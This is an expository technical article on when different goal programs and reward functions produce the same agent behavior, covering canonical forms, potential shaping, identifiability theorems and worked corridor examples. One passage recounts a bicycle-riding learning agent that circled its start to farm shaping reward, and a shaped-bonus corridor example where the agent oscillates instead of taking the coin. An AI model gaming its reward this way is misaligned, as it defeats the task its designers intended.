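# Goal programs that produce the same behavior: canonical forms, pruning, and when equivalent objectives must be kept apart

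## Goal programs and the senses in which two can be the same

A goal program is an objective written as an expression or a small piece of code. It takes a state of the world, a step from one state to the next, or a whole history of what an agent did, and returns a score. Researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence use goal programs to work out what an agent is pursuing. They list candidates, check each against the agent's behavior, and keep those that fit.

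Usually a great many goal programs fit an agent's observed behavior, for different reasons. Some are the same goal written in different ways, just as x + x and 2 × x are the same function. Others give different scores but always recommend the same actions. And some agree only because nobody has yet seen the agent in a situation where they would recommend different actions. Anyone who wants a usable list has to decide which of these differences to ignore. If they ignore too few, the list fills up with duplicates, but if they ignore too many, they may discard the agent's actual goal and keep a different one that has only matched it so far.

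### States, rewards and policies

A corridor has four cells, numbered 0 to 3 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 0 and moves left or right at each step (moving left from cell 0 only bumps it against the wall). A coin lies in cell 3, at the right-hand end of the corridor, and the episode ends when the agent enters that cell.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the layout and the agent's cell. The *actions* are left and right. A *transition* is a state, an action and the state that follows. A *reward function* gives each transition a number, and a *policy* gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state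 given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

The discount rate γ makes later reward count for less. The agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps from now multiplied by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.9 and reaching the coin gives a reward of 1, three moves right give rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. Bumping into the wall once beforehand reduces it to 0.9³ = 0.729. An optimal policy, meaning one with the highest expected return, therefore goes right in every cell.

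### From behavior back to a goal

In goal inference, or inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the agent's moves and looks for a reward function that would explain them. To do this, the observer must assume a *planner*, the rule by which the agent turns a reward function into a policy. The rule may be exact optimization, or a noisy choice that makes better actions more likely but not certain.

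Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) tried this with goal programs in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*. Participants invented 394 goals for a game in which the player launches a ball at some power and angle, and they recorded at least six shots at each goal. For every candidate goal, the researchers simulated shots at all combinations of 100 powers and 360 angles and scored them with the goal program. They smoothed the scores so that a near miss earned some credit, then converted them into a probability for each shot. They chose the candidate that made the recorded shots most probable. With two to eight candidates, the method did substantially better than chance but still made many mistakes.

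People supplied those candidates. A method that draws its candidates from a grammar will generate far more programs that compute the same function. No number of observed shots can distinguish such programs, because they assign every shot the same probability.

### A grammar of goals

A grammar is a set of rules that determine which goal programs can be written. *EcoSearch* (2024), a paper on searching for programs, treats a grammar as generating trees in which each operation is a node and its arguments are the branches.

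Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, built a grammar for goals that people come up with. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture and asked each to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They then translated 98 of these games by hand into a small language. Every program has a *preferences* section, which specifies what has to happen, and a *scoring* section, which turns the preferences into points. A setup section and ending conditions are optional.

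The basic elements of the language are predicates, which are true or false of a state, such as "the agent holds the ball" or "the ball is in the bin". The words `and`, `or` and `not` combine them, and other operators specify when they must be true. `once` requires a predicate in a single state, `hold` requires it in every state until the next condition takes over, and `then` chains such conditions over consecutive states. A throw is a chain of three conditions: the agent holds the ball (`once`), the ball is in motion and the agent does not hold it (`hold`), and the ball is at rest (`once`). If the final condition also requires the ball to be in the bin, and the scoring section counts how often the whole chain occurs, the program describes a game of indoor basketball. An interpreter turns the program into a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks the player's progress and outputs the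 score.

Language models can also write goal programs. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026), a language model translates a request, such as to knock the green ball into the red one, into an expression over true-or-false predicates. Running that expression on a simulated trace returns success or failure, plus partial credit between 0 and 1.

A grammar like this allows a writer or a search procedure to put `not` in front of `not`, join a condition to itself with `and`, or write 5 + 5 for 10. Davidson and colleagues wrote detectors for all of these. When they trained a model to tell the 98 human games from about 100,000 corrupted versions, redundant expressions were among the ten strongest signs of a corrupted game. They also drew 6,144,000 programs at random from the grammar, and only 11 passed a basic coherence check that every human game passes. Redundancy is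 just one of the 21 parts of that check (an unused variable is also enough to fail), so 11 is not a count of the distinct goals in the sample, but it gives an idea of how much of what a rich grammar can produce is clutter.

### Counting the copies

A small grammar shows where the clutter comes from. It has two atoms, "the next cell holds the coin" and "the next cell is the right-hand end", and two operators, `not` and `and`. The depth of an expression is the largest number of operators nested inside one another. The list for depth 0 contains only the two atoms. Each later list contains the atoms, `not` applied to each expression in the previous list, and `and` between any two expressions from that list. If one list has N expressions, the next has 2 + N + N². There are therefore 2, 8, 74 and 5,552 expressions up to depths 0, 1, 2 and 3, and 30,830,258 up to depth 4.

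With one atom, the constant is 1 instead of 2. For that case, the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *a(n+1) = a(n)^2 + a(n) + 1* gives the count as *c* raised to the power 2ⁿ, rounded down, where *c* is about 1.385. Each extra level therefore roughly squares the count.

The functions do not multiply like that. Two true-or-false inputs have four combinations, and a function is a choice of true or false for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions and never any more. The 5,552 expressions up to depth 3 cover 14 of them, at nearly 400 expressions per function. (The two stragglers, "exactly one of the two" and "both or neither", first appear at depth 4.)

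The number shrinks again if we count only differences that show up in the observed moves. In the corridor, the agent's first two moves take it to cells with neither coin nor end, and its third takes it to a cell with both. The other two combinations, a coin away from the end and the end without a coin, are never observed. With only two combinations observed, there are at most 2² = 4 patterns of output, and all 5,552 expressions fall into those four groups. The group that is true only on the final move contains four different functions: coin, right-hand end, both, and either.

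The same problem arises with arithmetic formulas. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) enumerated millions of one-variable formulas with up to six operators and treated two as equivalent if their outputs matched at every point of a fixed grid. This test is practical, but its result depends on the grid. For example, their grammar allows both x and √(x × x), which differ only when x is negative, so the test would treat them as equivalent on a grid without negative numbers.

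### Five programs for the corridor

Five goal programs are enough to show the kinds of duplicates. Under each one, an exact optimizer goes right from every cell of the corridor.

*Coin* gives a reward of 1 for entering the cell with the coin. *Redundant coin* gives a reward of 1 if the next cell holds the coin and it is not the case that the next cell does not hold the coin. *Doubled coin* gives a reward of 2 for entering the cell with the coin. *Right end* gives a reward of 1 for entering cell 3, whether or not the coin is there.

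*Shaped coin* adds the term γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the coin reward, where Φ is some function of states. Researchers call this potential shaping. Let Φ be 0, 1, 2 and 0 in cells 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rewards for the steps of the walk are then 0.9, 0.8 and −1. The return is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × (−1) = 0.81, the same as for Coin, even though the rewards look like those of a goal of avoiding the coin. The returns match because each step subtracts the Φ that the previous step added.

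Now change the layout. The agent starts in cell 1, the coin is in cell 0, and entering either end cell finishes the episode.

| Program | Scores on the three moves in the corridor | Return in the test layout, going left | Return in the test layout, going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Redundant coin | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubled coin | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Shaped coin | 0.9, 0.8, −1 | 0 | −1 |
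| Right end | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent with any of the four coin programs goes left, and only an agent with Right end goes right. The scores from the original corridor don't predict this difference, because Right end's scores match Coin's exactly on those three moves, while those of Doubled coin and Shaped coin don't.

### Five tests of sameness

Whether two goal programs are the same depends on the test applied, and five tests matter here. Each test sorts the programs into *equivalence classes*, sets whose members all count as the same under that test.

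The strictest test compares the programs' text after simplification. For example, a simplifier whose two rules delete double negations and repeated clauses turns Redundant coin into Coin, symbol for symbol. A text that no rule can change further is a *normal form*, and two programs pass if their normal forms are identical.

The next sense is *the same function on all inputs*. This test is wider because a simplifier can miss equivalences. For example, "coin, and either coin or right-hand end" is true exactly when "coin" is true, but neither of the two rules applies to it. A *canonical form* is one standard representative for an equivalence class, so equivalent programs always end up identical. The two-rule simplifier does not produce canonical forms for functions, though a better one might.

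In program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, two programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same output on each example input. This is narrower than the term's original meaning, which *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023) traces to work by Hennessy and Milner in 1980 on concurrent programs. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020) gives an example of pruning by this test. In a toy grammar for editing text, 80 programs are one operation deep, and discarding those that match an earlier program on the examples leaves 15.

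The idea is harder to apply to goals because someone watching an agent sees its moves but no scores. In program synthesis, by contrast, the examples include the right answers, so a program's outputs on them are what the user cares about. Coin and Right end give equal scores on the observed moves, but that is a fact about the two programs, and the observer still needs a planner to connect either one to what the agent did.

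The remaining tests use the planner. Two goals have *the same policy in one environment* if the planner produces the same policy from both in that environment. They have *the same policy in every environment* if this holds across a whole class of environments, which must be specified. For the corridor, the class is every layout with γ = 0.9 in which only the two end cells can be final. The limit on final cells is needed for Shaped coin. Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be 0 wherever an episode ends, and Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal under that condition. An episode that ended in cell 2, where Φ is 2, would break the condition.

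With exact optimization as the planner, the programs compare with Coin as follows.

| Program | Same text after simplification | Same function | Same outputs on the data | Same policy in the corridor | Same policy in every layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant coin | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Doubled coin | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shaped coin | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Right end | no | no | yes | yes | no |

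### Which tests imply which

Skalse and colleagues settle such questions for reward functions by checking whether one object can be computed from another. If g can be computed from f without looking at the reward function again, then any two reward functions that agree on f also agree on g, and f is "no more ambiguous" than g. The same reasoning works for programs. As long as the simplifier's rules are valid, the simplified text determines the function, so two programs with the same simplified text compute the same function. The function determines the outputs on any data, which can be looked up, and the policy in any environment, which can be found by running the planner. Two programs that produce the same policy in every environment also produce the same policy in any one of them.

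No other implications hold between the tests. Doubled coin has Coin's policy in every layout but different outputs on the data, and Right end has Coin's outputs on the data but a different policy in the test layout. Equal outputs on the data do not even guarantee equal policies in the environment that the data came from. For example, if Coin also gave a reward of 5 for each bump against the left-hand wall, the scores on the three observed moves would still be 0, 0 and 1, since the agent never bumped the wall. But an optimal agent would now stay in cell 0 and bump the wall forever, for a return of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. So a procedure that merges programs with equal outputs on the data can merge a goal that explains the agent's behavior with one that is inconsistent with it.

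The two tests that compare policies also depend on the planner. An agent that Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational chooses noisily instead of optimizing exactly, and the probability of an action grows exponentially with its advantage. In cell 2 under Coin, going right is worth 1 and going left first is worth 0.81, so with the noise parameter set to 10, the agent goes right about 87% of the time. Under Shaped coin, both values drop by 2 and the gap stays at 0.19, so the agent still goes right about 87% of the time. Under Doubled coin, the gap is 0.38 and the agent goes right about 98% of the time. An observer with enough data could therefore tell Doubled coin from Coin using only the agent's behavior in the corridor.

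## Proofs about rewards that behavior in one environment cannot tell apart

### A reward that every policy maximizes

A goal program that scores every transition 0 gives every policy a return of 0, so every policy is optimal under it. An observer listing the rewards that would make the corridor agent's moves optimal must therefore include this program along with Coin.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the zero reward. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they then treated choosing one reward from the set as an optimization problem.

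Sharing an optimal policy is not an equivalence relation, so it cannot be used to sort goals into classes and pick a representative from each. The zero reward shares an optimal policy with Coin and another with a reward of 1 for each bump against the left-hand wall, under which the best agent always goes left. But Coin and the bump reward have no optimal policy in common.

Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an optimal agent takes every optimal action with some positive probability. An agent with the zero reward would then sometimes go left, so the observer can rule out the zero reward if the policy never goes left. Real agents may break ties differently, and one that always goes right when indifferent would mislead the observer. The resulting error is mild, because although the observer infers too narrow a set of rewards, none of them makes a suboptimal action look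 optimal.

### Potential shaping

Designers of learning agents often add rewards along the way to guide the agent towards its task, but this can go wrong. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds 0.5 for every move to the right. Walking straight to the coin now has a return of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about 2.17. Walking to cell 2 and then moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever has a return of about 2.87, so the optimal agent never takes the coin.

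Ng, Harada and Russell traced well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The form is potential shaping, the change that turns Coin into Shaped coin. With Φ set to 0 in any state that ends the episode, the new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra terms along a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, discounting each step as usual:

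[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The other intermediate terms cancel in the same way, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the path ends, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 0, because γⁿ shrinks to 0 and Φ is bounded (there are finitely many states). In both cases the return changes by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the path begins. Every action an agent can take in state s starts a path from s, so shaping lowers the value of each action by the same Φ(s) and doesn't change which one is best.

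In Shaped coin, Φ is 0, 1, 2 and 0 in cells 0 to 3, so the extra terms on the way right are 0.9, 0.8 and −2. Their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0, so the return matches Coin's. The same cancellation holds for each choice the agent faces. The table gives each action's *Q-value*, the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy, here the optimal one.

| Cell | Coin: right | Coin: left | Shaped coin: right | Shaped coin: left | Gap under both |
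|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.1 | −0.271 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | −1 | −1.19 | 0.19 |

The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so it covers every environment with the same discount rate and final states. The 1999 paper also proves a converse, that no other additive bonus is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

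Shaping can also produce rewards that look different from the zero reward but are equivalent to it. Applying the same Φ to the zero reward gives rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and −2 on the way right. These look like a detailed set of preferences, yet every path from cell 0 has a return of 0. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward trivial if all policies have the same expected return under it.

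Even while an agent is still learning, its behavior often doesn't reveal whether its reward is shaped. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential function. Under a broad category of policies, the two behave identically. An observer who sees an agent learn unusually quickly could therefore attribute the speed to either a shaped reward or favorable initial Q-values.

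### Other changes that leave behavior alone

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in Doubled coin. This multiplies every return by that number too, so the order of the returns stays the same.

*Successor redistribution* needs an element of chance. Make the floor of cell 2 slippery, so that a move right reaches the coin with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Coin pays 1 for reaching cell 3 and 0 for slipping, an average of 0.8. Now pay 0.5 for reaching the coin and 2 for slipping. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 again, and an agent maximizing expected return behaves as before, even though the program now pays four times as much for a slip as for the coin. (The match holds for that slip probability only.)

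Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy's Q-values determine the reward up to exactly this change. The Q-value of an action is its expected reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the next state and action, so subtracting that second term from the Q-value gives the expected reward. The Q-values and the expected rewards for each state and action therefore determine each other, and neither depends on how the reward is split among the possible next states. In the original corridor, each action has only one possible next state, so the only rewards that can change are those of impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 0 straight to cell 3.

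The widest family consists of the *optimality-preserving transformations*. Each one assigns an arbitrary number Ψ(s) to every state s, then sets new rewards so that, for each action in s, the expected value of the reward plus γΨ(next state) equals Ψ(s) if the action was optimal under the old reward and is less than Ψ(s) otherwise. Ψ then satisfies the equation that defines optimal value under the new reward. That equation has only one solution, so Ψ is the new optimal value, and the optimal actions are the same as before. Conversely, any reward with the same optimal actions can be obtained this way, by using its optimal values as Ψ.

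If Ψ is 0 everywhere in the corridor, moves right must score 0 and moves left can score any negative number. One such reward, *Left penalty*, gives −1 for each move left. It doesn't involve the coin, and no combination of shaping and scaling turns it into Coin, but an exact optimizer with either goal always goes right.

The last change is to the scores of *unreachable transitions*. If we add a cell 4 beyond the coin, the agent never gets there, because entering cell 3 ends the episode. A program can therefore give the moves in cell 4 any score without changing the agent's behavior.

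An agent may never visit a state that it could reach. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1, with the coin still in cell 3, and Coin also gives a reward of 0.09 for each bump against the left-hand wall. From cell 0, bumping forever is worth 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 and walking to the coin is worth 0.81, so an agent placed there would stay. From cell 1, going left is worth 0.81 and going right is worth 0.9, so the agent goes right and never visits cell 0. Its behavior therefore doesn't reveal that its policy in cell 0 has changed. With a bump reward of 1, going left from cell 1 would be worth 9, and the agent would do so unless the program also subtracted more than 8.1 for that step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for an exact optimizer, rewards in unvisited states can vary almost freely as long as the rewards for stepping into those states compensate. A noisy agent eventually visits every state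 it can reach, so observing its paths instead of its full policy loses only information about the rewards of unreachable transitions.

### When a source of data is good enough

Skalse and colleagues organize these results by treating a data source as a function. It takes the true reward and returns what an observer would know after unlimited observation, such as the agent's policy. Two rewards belong to the same class if the function returns the same thing for both. The observer can identify the class that contains the true reward, but has no evidence about which reward in that class is the true one.

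Rewards can also be grouped by how the inferred reward will be used. If the aim is to compute an optimal policy, two rewards with the same optimal actions are interchangeable. A data source is sufficient for a given use if any two rewards that produce the same data are also interchangeable for that use, because the observer can then pick any reward that fits the data.

If the source is the noisy agent's policy and the noise parameter is known, Coin and Shaped coin fall into one class, Doubled coin into another and Left penalty into a third. This source is enough to compute an optimal policy for the corridor, because all four goals are in the same class for that use. An exact optimizer's policy, however, is not enough to predict a noisy agent whose noise parameter is 10. Coin and Left penalty are in the same class under that source, but in cell 2 the noisy agent would go right 87% of the time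 with Coin and more than 99.9% of the time with Left penalty.

Some data sources are incomparable, meaning that each rules out reward changes the other allows. For example, Q-values rule out shaping but allow successor redistribution, while the returns of whole trajectories rule out redistribution but allow some shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves strictly less ambiguity than either one alone. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguity when the environment is fixed, so adding another kind of data about the same environment may not help much.

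### What each kind of data leaves open

The original corridor has six possible moves, two in each of cells 0, 1 and 2, so a reward function there consists of six numbers. The last column of the table shows how many of them the data leave free when the true goal is Coin. A *fragment* is any finite stretch of a trajectory, possibly empty, and can start in any state, while a *whole trajectory* begins in a starting state.

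| What the observer knows exactly | What stays undetermined | Free numbers in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations | 6, within three inequalities |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, successor redistribution | 3 |
| Returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 in starting states, unreachable transitions | 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with Φ equal in all starting states, unreachable transitions | 3 |
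| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions | 0 |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Impossible transitions, positive scaling, and in some environments more | 1 |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping with Φ equal in all starting states, positive scaling and unreachable transitions | at least 4 |

The observer learns from the optimal policy only which of two actions is better in each of three cells, and those three inequalities don't determine any of the six numbers.

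The noisy policy determines three numbers, the gaps between the Q-values in cells 0, 1 and 2. With the noise parameter at 10, an agent pursuing Coin goes right about 69%, 85% and 87% of the time in these cells. Dividing the log-odds of going right by 10 gives gaps of 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19. Skalse and colleagues prove that nothing more about the reward can be recovered from the policy. If two rewards produce the same gaps, let Φ(s) be the difference between their values in state s. Shaping the first reward with this Φ gives it the second one's Q-values, and two rewards with the same Q-values differ only by successor redistribution. The result also holds for another standard planner, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

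Scaling is missing from that row only because the observer knows the noise parameter. Doubling every reward and halving the parameter gives the same choices, so an observer who has to estimate both the rewards and the parameter can never tell Doubled coin from Coin.

All of this assumes that a reward can be any function of state, action and next state, but a grammar may be far less expressive. If its programs depend only on the state and action, reward cannot be redistributed among next states, and the Q-values identify the reward completely. Some shaping is often still possible under this restriction. In a deterministic environment all of it is, because the state and action determine the next state. A grammar whose programs can output only 0 or 1 cannot express Shaped coin or Doubled coin, so a search through it would not find those duplicates. The theorems give the largest possible set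 of alternatives, and the observer's list can include only those that the grammar can express.

### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

A perfect judge reveals only which of two paths is better. A judge who makes mistakes is more informative, because the rate of mistakes also shows how much better that path is.

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action averages 1.5, so the agent should take it. If the 3 is reduced to 1.5, the average falls to 0.75 and the safe action becomes better. A perfect judge comparing outcomes would rank them the same way in both cases, with the large reward first, the safe reward second and nothing last. The change is a *zero-preserving monotonic transformation*, which keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero but can change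 the gaps between rewards. In some environments, noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments cannot distinguish a reward function from any such transformation of it. Of the sources in the table that Skalse and colleagues fully characterize, these comparisons are the only one that may not suffice for computing an optimal policy in the same environment.

In the noisy model, the odds that the judge prefers one path over another grow exponentially with the difference in their returns. With a noise parameter of 1, the judge picks the prize of 3 over the safe payment about 88% of the time, and the prize of 1.5 only about 62% of the time. The logarithm of the odds gives the difference in returns, which is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so comparing a single step with it gives the reward of that step. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine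 every reward except those of impossible transitions.

Skalse and colleagues point out that their result relies on the precise structure of the noise and on seeing every pair many times. If a judge instead made mistakes on 10% of all comparisons, no matter how far apart the options were, they would prefer the larger prize 90% of the time in both versions, and their choices would reveal only the order. The result also relies on a judge who can say whether one isolated step is better than nothing, which is an unusual question to ask a person.

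A perfect judge can also reveal how much better one trajectory is than another if the questions include gambles. Offered a sure payment of 1 or an even chance of 3 or nothing, the judge takes the gamble, but declines it if the 3 is reduced to 1.5. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem to show that preferences over all such gambles between whole trajectories determine the reward up to positive scaling, shaping with Φ equal in all starting states, and the rewards on unreachable transitions. In the corridor, this leaves four free numbers, none of which affects which policy is optimal.

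### Wrong planners and continuous spaces

The results so far assume that the observer has the right planner. Skalse and Abate study what happens when the observer assumes a different planner from the one that produced the behavior. They call the assumed planner robust if every reward the observer could infer from that behavior is equivalent to the true reward, under whatever notion of equivalence the application requires.

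Some errors are harmless by this standard. If the agent's noise parameter is 20 and the observer thinks it is 10, an agent pursuing Coin will appear to pursue Doubled coin. The inferred reward is twice the true reward, so it has the same optimal policy.

A wrong discount rate is much worse. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In the corridor, suppose a reward gives penalties of 0.081, 0.171 and 0.19 for going left in cells 0, 1 and 2, and nothing for going right. This reward perfectly reproduces the noisy choices of an agent pursuing Coin, whatever the discount rate. An observer who thinks that γ is 0.89 can shape it with a Φ of 100 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the fit will still look perfect to that observer. But at the agent's true discount rate of 0.9, the shaping terms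 no longer cancel, which leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1 for entering cell 1. Bumping the wall forever gives a total discounted penalty of only 0.081 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.81. So an error of 0.01 in one parameter may lead the observer to settle on a reward under which the best plan is never to leave cell 0.

Skalse and Abate also measure how much ambiguity about the reward a source leaves. Given a distance between reward functions, the *diameter* of a class is the largest distance between two of its members (strictly, the supremum). The largest diameter of any class is the worst case for that source, and the smallest is the best case. The measure depends on a good choice of distance. If the distance compares rewards number by number, every class that is closed under shaping has an infinite diameter, because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even though the shaping may not change behavior.

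Goals in the physical world raise a different problem, because positions and angles vary continuously. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterized the rewards that lead to a given policy when the planner includes a bonus for randomness. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends that kind of result from finite tables of states to very general state and action spaces, for a fixed number of steps and rewards that depend on state, action and time. Behavior again determines the reward only up to potential shaping, except that the reward can also change on any set of states and actions that the agent meets with probability zero.

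The addition matters for goal programs that involve actions such as launching a ball. If the launch angle can be any real number, a program that rewards only an angle of exactly 45 degrees gives a reward with probability zero, so it belongs in the same class as the zero reward. A program that rewards angles between 44 and 46 degrees does not belong in that class, even though the text of the two programs could differ only in a single tolerance.

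Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an exact test for whether adding an extra reward would leave the agent's behavior unchanged. The behavior stays the same if and only if, judged by the extra reward alone, each action the agent takes under its existing policy is, with probability one, no better or worse than the policy's average in that state.

### Unlimited data and a known planner

Most of these theorems describe an observer with unlimited data, but telling two goals apart can take many observations. In the corridor, a noisy agent pursuing Coin walks straight to the end about 51% of the time, and one pursuing Doubled coin about 79% of the time. A single straight walk therefore favors Doubled coin by about 1.55 to 1, even if the true goal is Coin. Tripled coin would fit that walk even better, and the fit keeps improving as the reward grows, because only the agent's mistakes count as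 evidence against a larger reward. If the true goal is Coin, it takes about 23 recorded choices in cell 2, on average, before the evidence favors it over Doubled coin by 20 to 1. The theorem proves that the noisy policy separates these two goals, but not how many choices an observer needs to see.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards that are weighted sums of a fixed list of features, and prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their error measure ignores any combination of weights that cannot be inferred from the behavior. They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better when the environment is deterministic and the true reward is one of these weighted sums. The rate does not carry over directly to a list of goal programs, because a grammar of separate programs is not a family of weighted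 sums.

The assumption of a known planner is harder to remove. An agent that maximizes Coin and an agent that minimizes the negative of Coin make the same moves, so no amount of data from any environment can tell them apart. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who prove that a learner that infers the planner and the reward together from the same behavior, and selects for joint simplicity, always admits degenerate solutions of this sort. People are also not exact optimizers, and human data differ measurably from data generated by the standard noisy planners. The theorem therefore guarantees that an observer has placed a person's goal in the right class in the table only if the person chooses in the way the observer assumed.

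## Proofs about which equivalences fail when conditions change

An observer can merge all goals that share a policy in the corridor if they only need to predict the agent's next walk down it. But people usually infer goals to predict behavior somewhere else. Robert Lucas raised this problem in economics in 1976, arguing that people's decision rules change with the economic policies they live under, so a model that only reproduces old behavior can't predict the effects of a new policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites his critique as a reason to look for the specific rewards an agent faces.

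The conditions that can change are the dynamics of the environment (the probability of each next state), the discount rate and the planner. Two programs that compute the same function always stay equivalent. Goals that differ as functions can still share a policy before a change, and the table shows whether they are certain to share one afterwards. The planner is an exact optimizer unless the row lists a different one.

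| What changes | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Successor redistribution | Other optimality-preserving changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | yes | yes | no | no |
| Discount rate | yes | no | yes | no |
| Planner, from exact to noisy | no | yes | yes | no |
| Planner, from exact to short-horizon | yes | no | yes | no |

### New dynamics

Shaping is safe under any dynamics because its terms cancel along any path the agent takes. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that for any other added term, there is some environment and some original reward for which the term makes the agent choose badly.

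To see why, suppose a bonus depends on the action, so that pressing a red button earns 0.2 more than pressing a blue one, even when both lead from the same state to the same next state. In an environment where both buttons do this, suppose the ordinary reward is 0.1 higher for blue. Blue is the better choice under the ordinary reward, but adding the bonus makes red score 0.1 more than blue.

A safe bonus F can therefore depend only on the two states. Suppose an environment offers two routes from state s to a final state e, one direct and one through state m. The direct route earns a bonus of F(s, e), and the detour earns F(s, m) + γF(m, e). If these differ, the ordinary rewards could favor the route with the smaller bonus by half the difference, and the agent would take the worse route. So a safe bonus must satisfy F(s, m) = F(s, e) − γF(m, e) for every s and m. If we write Φ(s) for −F(s,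 e), this becomes F(s, m) = γΦ(m) − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

Toryn Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a real failure of this kind. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it moved towards the goal.

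The proof shows only that a bad environment exists. A goal that differs from Coin in some other way may match it in many environments. Left penalty, read as a penalty of 1 for pressing the left button, matches Coin throughout the corridor. If someone swaps the two controls, an agent pursuing Coin presses left and reaches the coin, while one pursuing Left penalty presses right and bumps against the wall forever.

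Equivalences based on successor redistribution fail much more easily than those based on shaping when conditions change. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the true goal gives 0 for both. A goal that gives +10 for A and −10 for B has the same average, so behavior in this environment can't distinguish the two goals. If the probability of A rises to 0.9, the second goal's average becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. An agent that could take a safe reward of 1 instead would take it under the true goal and refuse it under the other.

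The 8 could have been any number, because a goal that gives x for A and −x for B averages 0 at even odds and 0.8x at the new odds, and we can choose any x. Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. For any set of target numbers, one for each state and action, some redistribution of the true reward keeps all the old averages and makes the new average equal the target wherever the dynamics differ. The rewards for each such action must solve two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. The coefficients are the old and new probabilities, and two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so a solution always exists.

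Skalse and Abate prove that even if the transition probabilities change only slightly, and in only one state, some rewards that fit the same behavior are as far apart in the new environment as rewards can be. But a small change has this effect only if the rewards are enormous. If the probability of A rises only to 0.501, x must be 4,000 to bring the average to 8. If the largest constant in the grammar is 10, the average can shift by no more than 0.02.

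The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state, since otherwise there is nothing to redistribute. Many natural goals have such rewards, including Coin, which rewards entering a cell. A modeler can sometimes avoid this dependence by adding states that record what just happened, but Skalse and colleagues point out that the observer may have no data on those states.

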